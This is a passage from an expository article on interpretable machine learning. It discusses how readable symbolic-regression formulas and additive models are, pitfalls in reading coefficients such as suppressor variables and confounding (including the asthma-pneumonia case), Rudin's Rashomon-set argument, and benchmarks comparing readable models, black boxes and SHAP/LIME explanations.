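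The score also doesn't reflect what the symbols stand for. MELD has a size of 16, nine operations and three logarithms, which gives it a score of 61.2, worse than sin(cos(a)). (The quiz contained no logarithms, so this score is an extrapolation.) A liver specialist would surely find MELD easier, because they know what creatinine is and expect risk to rise with it. The quiz used abstract variables, so it couldn't measure how much such knowledge helps. It also didn't test whether people could find a mistake in a formula.

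### Two rules for a transparent formula

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar object that size limits don't reflect how anyone actually analyses a formula. They assume that people understand a complicated expression by splitting it into parts, understanding each part, and then putting the parts back together. This leads them to two rules for building a formula that stays transparent:

1. Any function of a single variable is transparent, because a person can plot it. Applying such a function to a transparent expression gives another transparent expression.
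2. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two transparent expressions gives another one, as long as they have no inputs in common.

A formula that follows both rules contains each input only once. **Interval arithmetic**, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, illustrates the reason for this restriction. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x² always lies between 0 and 0.25. But interval arithmetic uses a range of 0 to 1 for both x and x², so it calculates a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. This range is too wide because the calculation allows x to be 0 while x² is 1, which can't happen. For x − y², where y is a separate input between 0 and 1, the range of −1 to 1 would be exactly right.

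The calculated range always contains the true result. *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (2018), a survey of proofs about partial differential equations, calls this property fundamental. A hospital could therefore trust an upper limit on a risk calculated this way, but the limit might be too loose to be useful.

The way a formula is written also affects the range calculated for it, as the survey notes. When x is between 0 and 1, writing the expression as x(1 − x) gives a range of 0 to 1. Writing it as ¼ − (x − ½)², where x appears only once, gives the exact range, 0 to 0.25. Both versions make identical predictions, but only the second lets a reader see the maximum straight away. Symbolic regression programs don't generally look for the most helpful version, so a person may have to rearrange a formula before learning much from it.

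Plotting can sometimes deal with a repeated input that algebra can't remove. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar give the example of a physics equation in which v/c, a speed divided by the speed of light, appears both above and below the division line. They replace everything that contains v/c with one curve, which a reader can plot. By their count, 86 of 100 equations in a standard physics collection follow the second rule.

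MELD follows both rules. MELD 3.0 breaks the second because sodium and bilirubin each appear twice, which is why finding the reversal for sodium took some algebra.

The two rules sometimes conflict with Virgolin's score. They allow sin(cos(a)) because its plot is a smooth wave between about −0.84 and 0.84. Virgolin's respondents mostly had to work from the symbols, and nesting was their biggest obstacle. So a formula's readability depends partly on whether the reader has a graph.

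A graph doesn't always help, though. The sine term in Chen and colleagues' body-fat equation obeys both rules, but its plot against neck size would look like a solid band. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar accept that some curves are hard to interpret and that many layers of functions add to the mental effort. They suggest that users may need extra restrictions. They draw on research into human problem solving but didn't test the rules on readers.

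### Data that no short formula fits

A short formula is useful only if it fits the data, and some simple patterns have no short formula. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar show this with measurements of how aluminium responds to stretching. Engineers plot the stress in the metal against the strain, which is how far it has stretched. At room temperature, the curve climbs in a straight line, bends, rises slowly to a peak and then falls until the metal breaks. An engineer can describe each stage in a few words.

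The researchers ran PySR, the symbolic regression program described earlier, on the curve for aluminium at 300°C. These are four of the formulas it found, where x is the strain and R² measures how well the formula fits (1 is perfect):

| Size | Formula for stress | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.3 × e^(−x) | 0.163 |
| 5 | 78.8 − 285x | 0.529 |
| 10 | 147 × cos(8.58x − 0.429) − 71.5 | 0.770 |
| 18 | 168 × cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x))) × (x − 2.03)) − 88.1 | 0.970 |

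The formula of size 5 is easy to read but badly wrong. It gives a stress of 78.8 before the metal is stretched. The formula of size 18 fits well, but it nests an exponential inside a cosine inside another cosine, and no part of it corresponds to a stage of stretching.

A patient reader with a calculator can still learn something about the formula's behaviour. The stress is roughly 0 at x = 0, about 80 at x = 0.01 and about 56 at x = 0.1, so it rises sharply and then declines. But people study a black box the same way, by entering values and looking at the outputs. The formula's one remaining advantage is that mathematicians can differentiate it or compute safe bounds for it.

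Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's solution is to let formulas include plotted curves. They call the result a shape arithmetic expression, and it combines the curves of a GAM with the products and ratios of an ordinary equation. They tried it on simulated data about heating ice, where the task was to predict the final temperature from the energy added, the mass and the starting temperature. PySR's best formula had a size of 40 and an R² of 0.867. Theirs reached 0.999 with this:

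final temperature = s₁(energy / mass + s₂(starting temperature))

Here s₁ and s₂ are curves. The first rises, stays flat while the ice melts, rises again, stays flat while the water boils, and rises once more. The width of the second flat stretch gives the energy needed to boil away a gram of water as 540.91 calories, compared with a true value of 540. The model is very easy to read, but the simulation had only three inputs and followed known laws, whereas patient data doesn't. The method also took over two hours on one small dataset, while XGBoost, a widely used black-box method, took a fraction of a second.

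To learn how a system changes over time, a scientist normally finds an equation and then analyses it. Kacprzyk's doctoral thesis, *Transparent machine learning for scientific modelling beyond closed-form equations* (2026), instead proposes models that describe the system's behaviour directly, so that people can check and edit the description. If that works well in practice, it weakens the case for equations in particular, because the description is what most readers wanted from the equation.

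### An expert rates the formulas

Quizzes and rules leave out the knowledge a specialist brings to a formula. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* praises symbolic regression because people can inspect how its models generate predictions, but says that its value over other approaches "remains unproven". According to *ERBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for equation-finding programs, SRBench++ introduced ratings by experts.

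In *SRBench++* (2024), de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues compared 12 symbolic regression programs that other teams had entered in a competition. One task was to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. An infectious-disease expert, M. S. Majumder, rated the formulas from 1 to 5 on the statement "I trust this model". The final score combined this rating with accuracy and simplicity using the harmonic mean, an average that drops sharply if any one of the three is low.

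Of the eight programs in the final ranking, one called uDSR scored highest, with 5.75, and the lowest scored 2.72. uDSR's formula for deaths was nearly linear, with one interaction between inputs, and de Franca and colleagues describe it as simple and plausible. That fits the quiz results, where plain arithmetic did best.

However, the study provides little evidence about how well people can read formulas. The only expert was also a co-author, as de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023) state in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, their earlier paper on the competition. The expert saw each formula alongside the program's name, its accuracy and simplicity scores, and graphs of its predictions against the real figures. A high rating could therefore mean that the formula made sense to the expert, or just that the graphs looked good. Each program ran ten times, and the expert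 saw only the most accurate result, although the rules in Cava Lab's *2022 SRBench Competition* had specified the one with median accuracy. The study also had no black-box model for comparison, so the ratings can't show whether an expert would trust a formula more than a network with equally good graphs.

De Franca and colleagues report, under the heading "Manual inspection is still a challenge", that the expert could inspect an expression only when it was of a reasonable size, and had to decide what counted as interpretable before comparing any models. They also doubt their measure of simplicity, which is based on size, because f(x) + h(x) × g(x), with a size of 8, can be easier to reason about than f(g(h(x))), with a size of 4.

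Another of their tests used artificial data with 20 inputs, of which only the odd-numbered ones had any effect. Judged on accuracy, simplicity and avoiding irrelevant inputs together, the best formula came from PySR:

7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇

This is about as readable as a formula with five inputs can be. It uses only arithmetic and a square, contains each input once, and follows both of Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's rules. A reader could calculate its output, find its limits or prove that it rises with x₁. But a reader couldn't tell from the formula that x₂ and x₆ are random noise, which the researchers knew only because they had written the true formula themselves.

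## What the coefficients of a formula do not show

A formula shows how a model combines its inputs into a prediction, but not why the outcome happens. MELD, for example, gives a higher score to patients whose blood clots slowly, because a failing liver makes too few clotting proteins. Warfarin, a common blood thinner, also slows clotting. If it raises a patient's INR, a measure of clotting time, from 1.0 to 2.5, the MELD score goes up by about 10 points, although the liver is no worse. The equation doesn't distinguish between these two causes of slow clotting, so a doctor has to know about the warfarin to discount the extra points.

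A coefficient is the weight a formula gives to an input. An input with a positive coefficient may not actually raise the risk, and one with a large coefficient may not matter much. This can happen even when the formula predicts well and the reader understands every symbol in it.

### Different weights, same predictions

Suppose a hospital records systolic pressure (S), diastolic pressure (D) and pulse pressure (P), which is the gap between them, S − D. These three invented formulas give every patient the same score:

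| Formula | Apparent effect of diastolic pressure |
|---|---|
| 0.03 × S + 0.01 × D | Raises the score |
| 0.04 × S − 0.01 × P | None |
| 0.05 × S − 0.01 × D − 0.02 × P | Lowers the score |

For a patient with readings of 150 and 90, all three formulas give 5.4. People usually read a weight as the change in the score when one input rises by one and the others stay the same. But in the last formula, diastolic pressure can't rise while systolic and pulse pressure both stay the same.

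The same problem arises when inputs are only correlated. Suppose two blood tests, A and B, nearly always give equal results. Then 2A, A + B and 5A − 3B predict about equally well, and small chance variations in the data determine which one a program finds. When both results are 10, all three formulas give 20. But if another hospital's laboratory measures B as 14 when A is 10, the formulas give 20, 24 and 8.

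Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, tested the effect of removing duplicated inputs from models of cardiovascular risk. They dropped composites such as body mass index (BMI) and kept the measurements used to calculate them, which for BMI are height and weight. For models trained at a single hospital, this raised the AUC at other hospitals by 0.030. For models trained on only 250 people, the gain was 0.085.

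A short formula tends to hide this problem, because a search that penalises size will keep test A or B and drop the other. A reader may then conclude that the dropped test is irrelevant. Tan, Lengerich and colleagues (2020) found that GAMs with few inputs can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups of people. They also found that different ways of training a GAM can produce equally accurate models that contradict each other.

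### An input that only cancels noise

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. Leaving out random variation, their simplified equation for the test result is:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes

Carbohydrate is the number of grams eaten, and diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for those who don't. Here are four such patients:

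| Diabetes | Carbohydrate | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 85 |
| No | 100 | 125 |
| Yes | 0 | 125 |
| Yes | 100 | 165 |

Two of them have a glucose of 125, one because of breakfast and the other because of diabetes, so glucose alone can't tell them apart. Rearranging the equation gives a formula that can:

diabetes = 0.025 × glucose − 0.01 × carbohydrate − 2.125

The formula is correct for all four patients. It gives breakfast a negative weight only to subtract the part of the glucose reading that came from food. Breakfast on its own doesn't help predict diabetes, because half of the patients who ate have the disease and so do half of those who didn't. An input like this is called a **suppressor variable**. Someone who took its negative weight at face value would wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

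The weight on a suppressor can even be the largest in the formula. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, constructed an example with two channels of brain data. One channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the condition to be detected, and the other had a correlation of 0.04. The best weighted sum of the two had a correlation of 0.92, but it gave the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong part of the brain.

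For linear models, their remedy is to calculate how each input varies with the model's output instead of using the weights. In the breakfast example, the output averages 0.5 both among patients who ate and among those who didn't, so carbohydrate gets a value of zero. Glucose averages 145 when the output is 1 and 105 when it is 0, so it gets a positive value.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that explanation methods should have to pass formal tests. One test is whether a method has the **statistical association property**, which means it assigns importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods fail this test, including LIME and common versions of SHAP. Reading the weights of a linear model or the curves of a GAM as signs of importance also fails.

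One published example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model would give age a weight to correct the reading. The same can happen with a protected attribute such as sex. A weight on sex in a hiring formula may exploit a difference between men and women, or it may remove an irrelevant difference from another input. An auditor can't tell which from the weight alone.

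*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that examples like these refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret, for which it cites Rudin among others. That seems too strong. Anyone can still work out what the breakfast formula will predict, so it is still simulatable. It is less decomposable, because the −0.01 means nothing without the glucose term. A reader who knows how the blood test works could guess why the formula subtracts breakfast, whereas a network might do the same subtraction where no one would see it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues themselves accept that a model with few inputs leaves people with fewer to investigate.

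In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) extended the correction to GAMs and tried it on a model of hospital deaths. They found that the model used one input that was uninformative about death, and used another in the opposite direction from that input's own relationship with death.

Examining inputs one at a time also has a weakness, as Martin and Haufe point out, because some inputs matter only in combination. Suppose one drug raises potassium, another lowers it, and patients are harmed if they take exactly one of the two. If half of the patients take each drug, independently of the other, then half of those taking a given drug are harmed, and so are half of those not taking it. Each drug therefore looks irrelevant when examined alone, even though the two together determine the outcome.

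### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which learned if-then rules, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

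Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a hospital that decided admissions by a rule that rated asthma as low-risk would have sent these patients home, without the care that had kept their death rate low. Testing the models on more past patients would not have exposed the danger. Those patients had received the same care, so rating asthma as low-risk would have made a model look more accurate.

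The researchers reasoned that the networks must also have learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew of ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight to zero or to a positive number.

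About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with some added terms for pairs of inputs on one of the original datasets, of 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern appeared again. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original study hadn't recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

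This is good evidence for readable models. People saw a dangerous pattern before it harmed anyone and could remove it without rebuilding the model. For lung disease and chest pain, reading the model also revealed likely problems that no one had been looking for. Caruana (2017) concludes that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it on patients.

However, the researchers recognised the asthma rule as dangerous only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. With a less well understood condition, they could have mistaken a similar rule for a discovery. Caruana and colleagues were less sure about chest pain and lung disease, and recommended investigating those terms further before anyone edited them. Doctors would also be much less likely to notice a weight that had the right sign but the wrong size. If intensive care had been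 a little less effective, asthma would have had a small positive weight, which would have looked sensible but still been far too low for a patient treated at home.

The repair also had limits. Setting the asthma weight to zero treats asthma patients as if they had no asthma, which still understates their risk. A positive weight is better, but the data can't show how large it should be, because so few asthma patients went without intensive care. Deleting asthma and refitting the model could also shift some of its negative weight to a correlated input, such as wheezing, which was one of the 46 inputs in the later study.

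The rule-based system revealed the problem in the data, so someone could also argue that the deployed model didn't need to be readable. A hospital could inspect its data with a readable model, correct them, and then train a network. That would have fixed the asthma problem, but it wouldn't have addressed the researchers' worry about what else the network had learned.

### Causes missing from the formula

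In the pneumonia data, asthma led to better care, and the models had no term for care. A related problem is **confounding**, where something outside the formula affects both an input and the outcome. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular disease built on records from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic pressure of 120 and takes blood pressure drugs, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If a doctor changes only the entry for the drugs to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%.

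Stopping the drugs would not make her safer. The likely explanation is that earlier high blood pressure, which the model has no term for, led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also damaged patients' health. The 8% is the risk for similar women who were never on the drugs or had already stopped, and they may differ from her in ways the model doesn't record.

Adding more inputs doesn't always help. A model of covid-19 deaths, built on the records of more than 17 million UK adults, gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. It also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so the disease terms probably absorbed some of the harm from smoking. The model's developers warned against interpreting the weights as causal effects. Policymakers still took smoking to be protective at first, a false and dangerous conclusion that the readable weight made easier to draw. France nearly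 left smokers out of its shielding policies for people at high risk.

### What a reader needs besides the formula

To judge a weight, a reader needs to know who was in the dataset, what treatment they received and what each recorded value means. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No one had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues noticed this because the graph for heart rate had an odd shape, so a readable model can at least prompt someone to check the data.

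The reader also needs a causal account of which inputs cause the outcome, which result from it and which share a cause with it. Researchers often draw this as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. In the breakfast example, arrows run from diabetes to glucose and from carbohydrate to glucose. No arrow links carbohydrate to diabetes, so the negative weight can't mean that breakfast protects against diabetes.

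Martin and Haufe use such diagrams to correct Shapley values, the importance scores on which SHAP is based. In another of their artificial examples, ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI appear to lower the risk of diabetes. This happened because, among people with the same blood sugar, a high BMI is another possible explanation for that level, so diabetes is less likely. The corrected scores linked a high BMI to a higher risk, as doctors would expect. But the method depends on having the right diagram, which they acknowledge often takes expert knowledge because data alone generally can't supply it.

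When a model is meant to guide treatment, van Geloven and colleagues want its developers to predict the outcome under each option. In the pneumonia study, that would have meant estimating each patient's risk of death if treated at home. Randomised trials can provide such estimates fairly directly, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. With ordinary hospital records, researchers have to rely on causal assumptions they can't fully check.

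Lai and colleagues put some of this outside knowledge into the model. Doctors prescribe statins to people at high risk, and the drugs lower their cholesterol, so low cholesterol can be associated with high risk in the data. In one group of patients, machine-learning models without constraints predicted that lowering cholesterol would increase the risk for at least 46% of people. Lai and colleagues therefore used published studies to set a direction or a range for the weights of known risk factors before looking at any outcomes. Setting only the direction wasn't enough, because six established risk factors, including total cholesterol, then got a weight of zero in most fits.

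With the full set of constraints, lowering cholesterol never raised anyone's predicted risk. For models trained at one hospital, the average AUC at the others also rose from 0.656 to 0.725. With pooled data from all 33 hospitals, models without constraints did about as well, so the constraints improved accuracy mainly where data were scarce. The approach also depends on earlier research into the risk factor. For new measurements from CT scans, Lai and colleagues had to estimate the weights from the patient data, guided at most by an expected direction of effect.

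## Accuracy, and the alternative of explaining a black box

Rudin argues that on most tables of medical or court records, a simple model predicts about as well as a complex one. A hospital would have a strong reason to use a network, and check it some other way, if the network predicted deaths much better than any readable formula, but she thinks this is rare. She also argues that adding an explanation to a black box is no substitute for a readable model, because the explanation must be wrong about the black box in some cases.

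### Why a simple model might predict as well

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The **Rashomon set** is all the models that predict a given dataset about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f for which

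error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

The error is the average error on the training data, and θ is how much extra error people will accept. If the best model misclassifies 20% of patients and θ is one percentage point, the set includes every model that misclassifies at most 21%.

Rudin argues that a large and varied Rashomon set probably includes a model people can read. If 1% of 100,000 possible models are good, and 500 models chosen at random are simple, the chance that none of the simple ones is good is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, that chance rises to about 61%. Semenova and colleagues prove theorems about this random case, but they call it artificial because simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones.

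They also prove a more realistic theorem. It treats each model as a point, with the distance between two points showing how much the models' predictions differ. The theorem has three conditions:

1. A small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its error.
2. Every good complex model has a simple model within a short distance, δ.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole balls of radius δ.

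Each ball then contains at least one simple model, which must be good because every model in the ball is good. If 12 balls fit into the set without overlapping, the set contains at least 12 good simple models.

The argument depends mainly on the requirement that every good complex model have a simple model that closely approximates it, which nearly assumes the conclusion. Whether this requirement holds depends on the number of inputs. If risk rises steadily from 0 to 1 with age, a step function with ten levels can match it to within 0.05. With ten inputs, the steps become a grid of boxes, and the standard guarantee for a fixed grid requires about 1,000 times as many boxes to halve the error. A model with that many boxes is no longer simple. Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

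*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) adds the restriction that the outcome must be noisy. Whether a patient will die within a year is noisy, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. A complex model tends to fit some of this chance variation and then does worse on new patients, so analysts switch to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class predicts about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents this as a four-step path from noise to simpler models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) includes a direct proof that noise enlarges the share of good models, but the proof covers only ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and only noise in the inputs, not in the outcomes.

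By "simple", Rudin means any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including GAMs and carefully optimised decision trees. She considers plain linear models too simple for most medical and criminal justice problems. The risk of rearrest, for example, falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't fit. So her argument, if correct, gives reason to expect an accurate readable model, but not an accurate short equation. The difference in accuracy can be large. On the intensive-care task, a GAM easily beat Deng and colleagues' gated formulas, although the targets there contained too little noise for Rudin's argument to apply.

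To guess whether the Rashomon set is large, Semenova and colleagues suggest a simple check, running several standard methods to see if they all perform about equally well. They also tried models of increasing complexity on 52 public datasets. On every dataset, the training error fell at first and then barely improved as complexity increased, while the share of good models shrank.

### Where simple models have kept up

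Rudin found an early counterexample to Breiman's view that accurate models usually had to be complex. In a published reply to Breiman, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported that models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on test data. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. The organisers of a 2018 competition on credit data asked for black boxes with explanations, but an additive model that needed no separate explanation did as well as the black boxes.

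Readability can also raise accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records, some more than a century old. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Engineers could read the simpler models and point out problems in the records, and fixing these problems led to much larger improvements. A benchmark on a fixed dataset can't measure this benefit.

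Her best-known comparison involves COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of three rules that a computer found. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Typing errors are also less likely to affect the rules, because they need fewer entries. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. But COMPAS is a hand-made score, not a network, so the comparison is better evidence about secrecy and unnecessary inputs than about neural networks.

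### What recent benchmarks found

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretable-by-design models on 216 real datasets. The task was to predict a number in 137 of them and a yes-or-no outcome in the other 79.

For tasks that predict a number, Billa and colleagues measured accuracy with R². The explainable boosting machine, a type of GAM that learns its curves from many small decision trees, ranked first. Symbolic regression with PySR was in the next group, but a direct comparison of R² values found no statistically significant difference between it and the explainable boosting machine. Symbolic regression also predicted better than linear regression, which Billa and colleagues say agrees with earlier work by La Cava and colleagues, who published the SRBench benchmark in 2021.

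The formulas were less competitive on larger datasets. Giving PySR more time didn't help, because the formulas stayed very small however many examples there were. Billa and colleagues suspect that PySR's selection rule penalises length too heavily. If so, the rule that keeps the formulas readable also stops them from using patterns that can only be found in large datasets.

Many high-stakes predictions are about yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or arrest. For outcomes of this kind, Billa and colleagues left out symbolic regression and compared seven other methods using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags. The boosting machine had a slight lead, one simple method did badly, and the other methods' scores overlapped. That fits Rudin's view that many models do about equally well, but the study compared readable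 models only with each other, so it can't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by avoiding black boxes.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) trained four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 public datasets, eight of which had yes-or-no outcomes. On those eight, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. Only three of the eight datasets were about patients, and the others included spam emails and wine quality. The black-box figure is an average over the four methods, so the best black box for each dataset may have had a bigger lead.

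A more realistic test comes from Denmark, where 25% to 30% of students drop out of higher education. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) used national records to predict which students would finish their degrees. Ranking students by grade average and programme gave an AUC of at most 0.646. With more detailed grades, logistic regression and boosted trees both reached 0.685. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, read the grades as a sequence and reached 0.696, but an older type of sequence network reached only 0.674. Most of the improvement came from replacing the existing ranking with any of these models, and added complexity contributed relatively little.

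None of these studies included networks pretrained on many other tables, so the studies may understate what the best black boxes can now do.

### What a gap in AUC means in cases

An AUC of 0.900 means that if we pick one person who has the outcome and one who doesn't, the model gives the first a higher score 90% of the time. At 0.917, the model ranks 17 more pairs in every 1,000 correctly. Hospitals make decisions about individual patients, so the number of pairs doesn't show how much this gain would matter in practice.

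To convert AUC into patients, we need to assume something about the scores. Suppose they follow a bell curve in each group, with equal widths, and the hospital sets its cut-off so that it wrongly flags 10% of the people without the outcome. Then:

share of true cases flagged = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table applies this formula to the gaps in four studies, including two from earlier sections. The case counts are rough estimates, not results the researchers reported.

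| Study | Readable model: AUC | Black box: AUC | Flagged per 100 true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues, students dropping out | Logistic regression: 0.685 | Transformer: 0.696 | 27 and 29 |
| Selbæk and Hammer, eight datasets | Additive model: 0.900 | Average of four types: 0.917 | 70 and 75 |
| La Cava and colleagues, resistant hypertension | Six-term formula: 0.93 | Random forest: 0.96 | 79 and 88 |
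| Guo and colleagues, deaths in cirrhosis | Logistic regression: 0.80 | Neural network: 0.88 | 46 and 65 |

The liver result is the hardest for Rudin to explain. Both models used the same 41 inputs and the outcome was noisy, yet of every 100 patients who went on to die, the network would flag about 19 more than logistic regression would. She could reply that logistic regression is the kind of linear model she considers too simple, and that a GAM might close much of the gap. That is plausible, but someone would have to test it on the same patients.

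Small gaps can matter too when a decision affects a whole country. Nielsen and colleagues simulated a policy in which each Danish programme turned away the 10% of its students whom a model ranked lowest. They estimated that using logistic regression instead of the existing rankings would raise government revenue by $86 million a year. Using the transformer, which scored 1.1 points higher, would add another 136 graduates and $31 million, or about $230,000 for each extra graduate. Nielsen and colleagues think this could pay for a lot of extra regulatory work, but doubt that a transformer could meet the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

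The estimates are based on students whom Danish universities admitted, so they can't show how well the models would rank other applicants. Staff overriding the model's decisions costs an estimated $15.6 million a year. A readable model would reduce that cost only if it helped staff identify which predictions to override.

### The case against explaining a black box

An organisation could keep the more accurate black box and use a method such as SHAP to explain its outputs. Rudin objects that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. So an explanation simpler than the black box must differ from it somewhere. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

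An explanation can also match a model's predictions without describing how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The effect of race in ProPublica's model could have come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

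The argument holds for explanations meant to reproduce a model's output, but a statement about a model can be incomplete without being false. For instance, a proof that a network's predicted risk never falls as creatinine rises is useful and holds for every patient. Rudin suggests calling most explanations "summaries of predictions", and a summary can be accurate. The danger is that a doctor will mistake the summary for an account of how the model reached a particular decision.

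Explaining a model also adds software that can fail. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME program stores two copies of its results for models that predict a number, one with the signs reversed. Reading the copy that a programmer would naturally choose reverses every explanation, so an input that raises the risk appears to lower it. They caught the mistake during development, but a hospital might use the reversed explanations without noticing.

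### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Rudin's argument shows that an explanation must lose something, but not how much. Selbæk and Hammer measured the loss by using explanations to make predictions. SHAP gives each patient one contribution per input, and these add up to the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output. The researchers turned the contributions into a predictor in three steps:

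1. For each input, they sorted the training patients into about 20 groups by value and averaged the contributions within each group.
2. They joined the averages to make a curve.
3. For a new patient, they read each curve at the patient's own value and added the readings to a constant.

Suppose the constant is 0.20, and the curves give +0.10 for the patient's age, +0.05 for blood pressure and −0.03 for creatinine. The rebuilt prediction is the sum, 0.32. At this stage the researchers fitted only the constant to the outcomes or to the black box's outputs, so the accuracy of the rebuilt predictions comes from the explanation.

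| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's argument. The black boxes were more accurate than the additive model, and the SHAP curves contained nearly as much information about the outcome as the additive model did. An organisation could therefore keep the accuracy of the black box and lose little of the information a readable model would have provided.

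However, the curves were worse at reproducing the black boxes than at predicting outcomes. Across all 13 datasets, the rebuilt SHAP predictions had an average R² of 0.798 against the black boxes' outputs, so they missed about a fifth of the variation. AUC doesn't fully show this gap because it depends only on how a model ranks people. Noise in the outcomes also makes two models look more alike than they are.

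Much of what the curves miss comes from interactions between inputs, as with the two drugs from the previous section, which harm patients who take exactly one of them. For a patient who takes only drug A, a perfect model outputs 1, compared with an average of 0.5. SHAP divides this difference of 0.5 equally, giving +0.25 for taking A and +0.25 for not taking B. The contributions add up correctly, but a doctor might conclude that stopping A would lower the risk by 0.25, when the risk would actually fall from 1 to 0. Averaging the contributions over patients loses even more information. Among those who take A, the contributions of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel out, so the curve for A is flat and the rebuilt prediction is 0.5 for everyone.

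An additive model's predictions would also miss this interaction, but the doctor would be reading the model that made them. With a black box, the doctor sees a prediction of 1 next to curves that suggest 0.5. The curves don't show whether the black box found a real interaction or made a mistake. These disagreements matter most for detecting errors, and a small average gap in AUC doesn't make them easier to resolve.

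The averages also leave out one dataset, which Selbæk and Hammer dropped because, for one type of black box, predictions from another explanation method were far worse than guessing the model's average output. They note that dropping it removed evidence for their own theory, which predicts trouble when inputs are strongly related. Some common checks wouldn't have caught such failures. When the researchers deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged version scored better on two popular quality measures, complexity and sparseness, about two times out of three.

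Their test doesn't measure human understanding. A computer reads every curve exactly and adds the values without error, so an explanation spread over forty inputs could score well and still be useless to a doctor. Only studies with people can show whether a reader gets as much from the curves as the computer does.

### Images, text and language models

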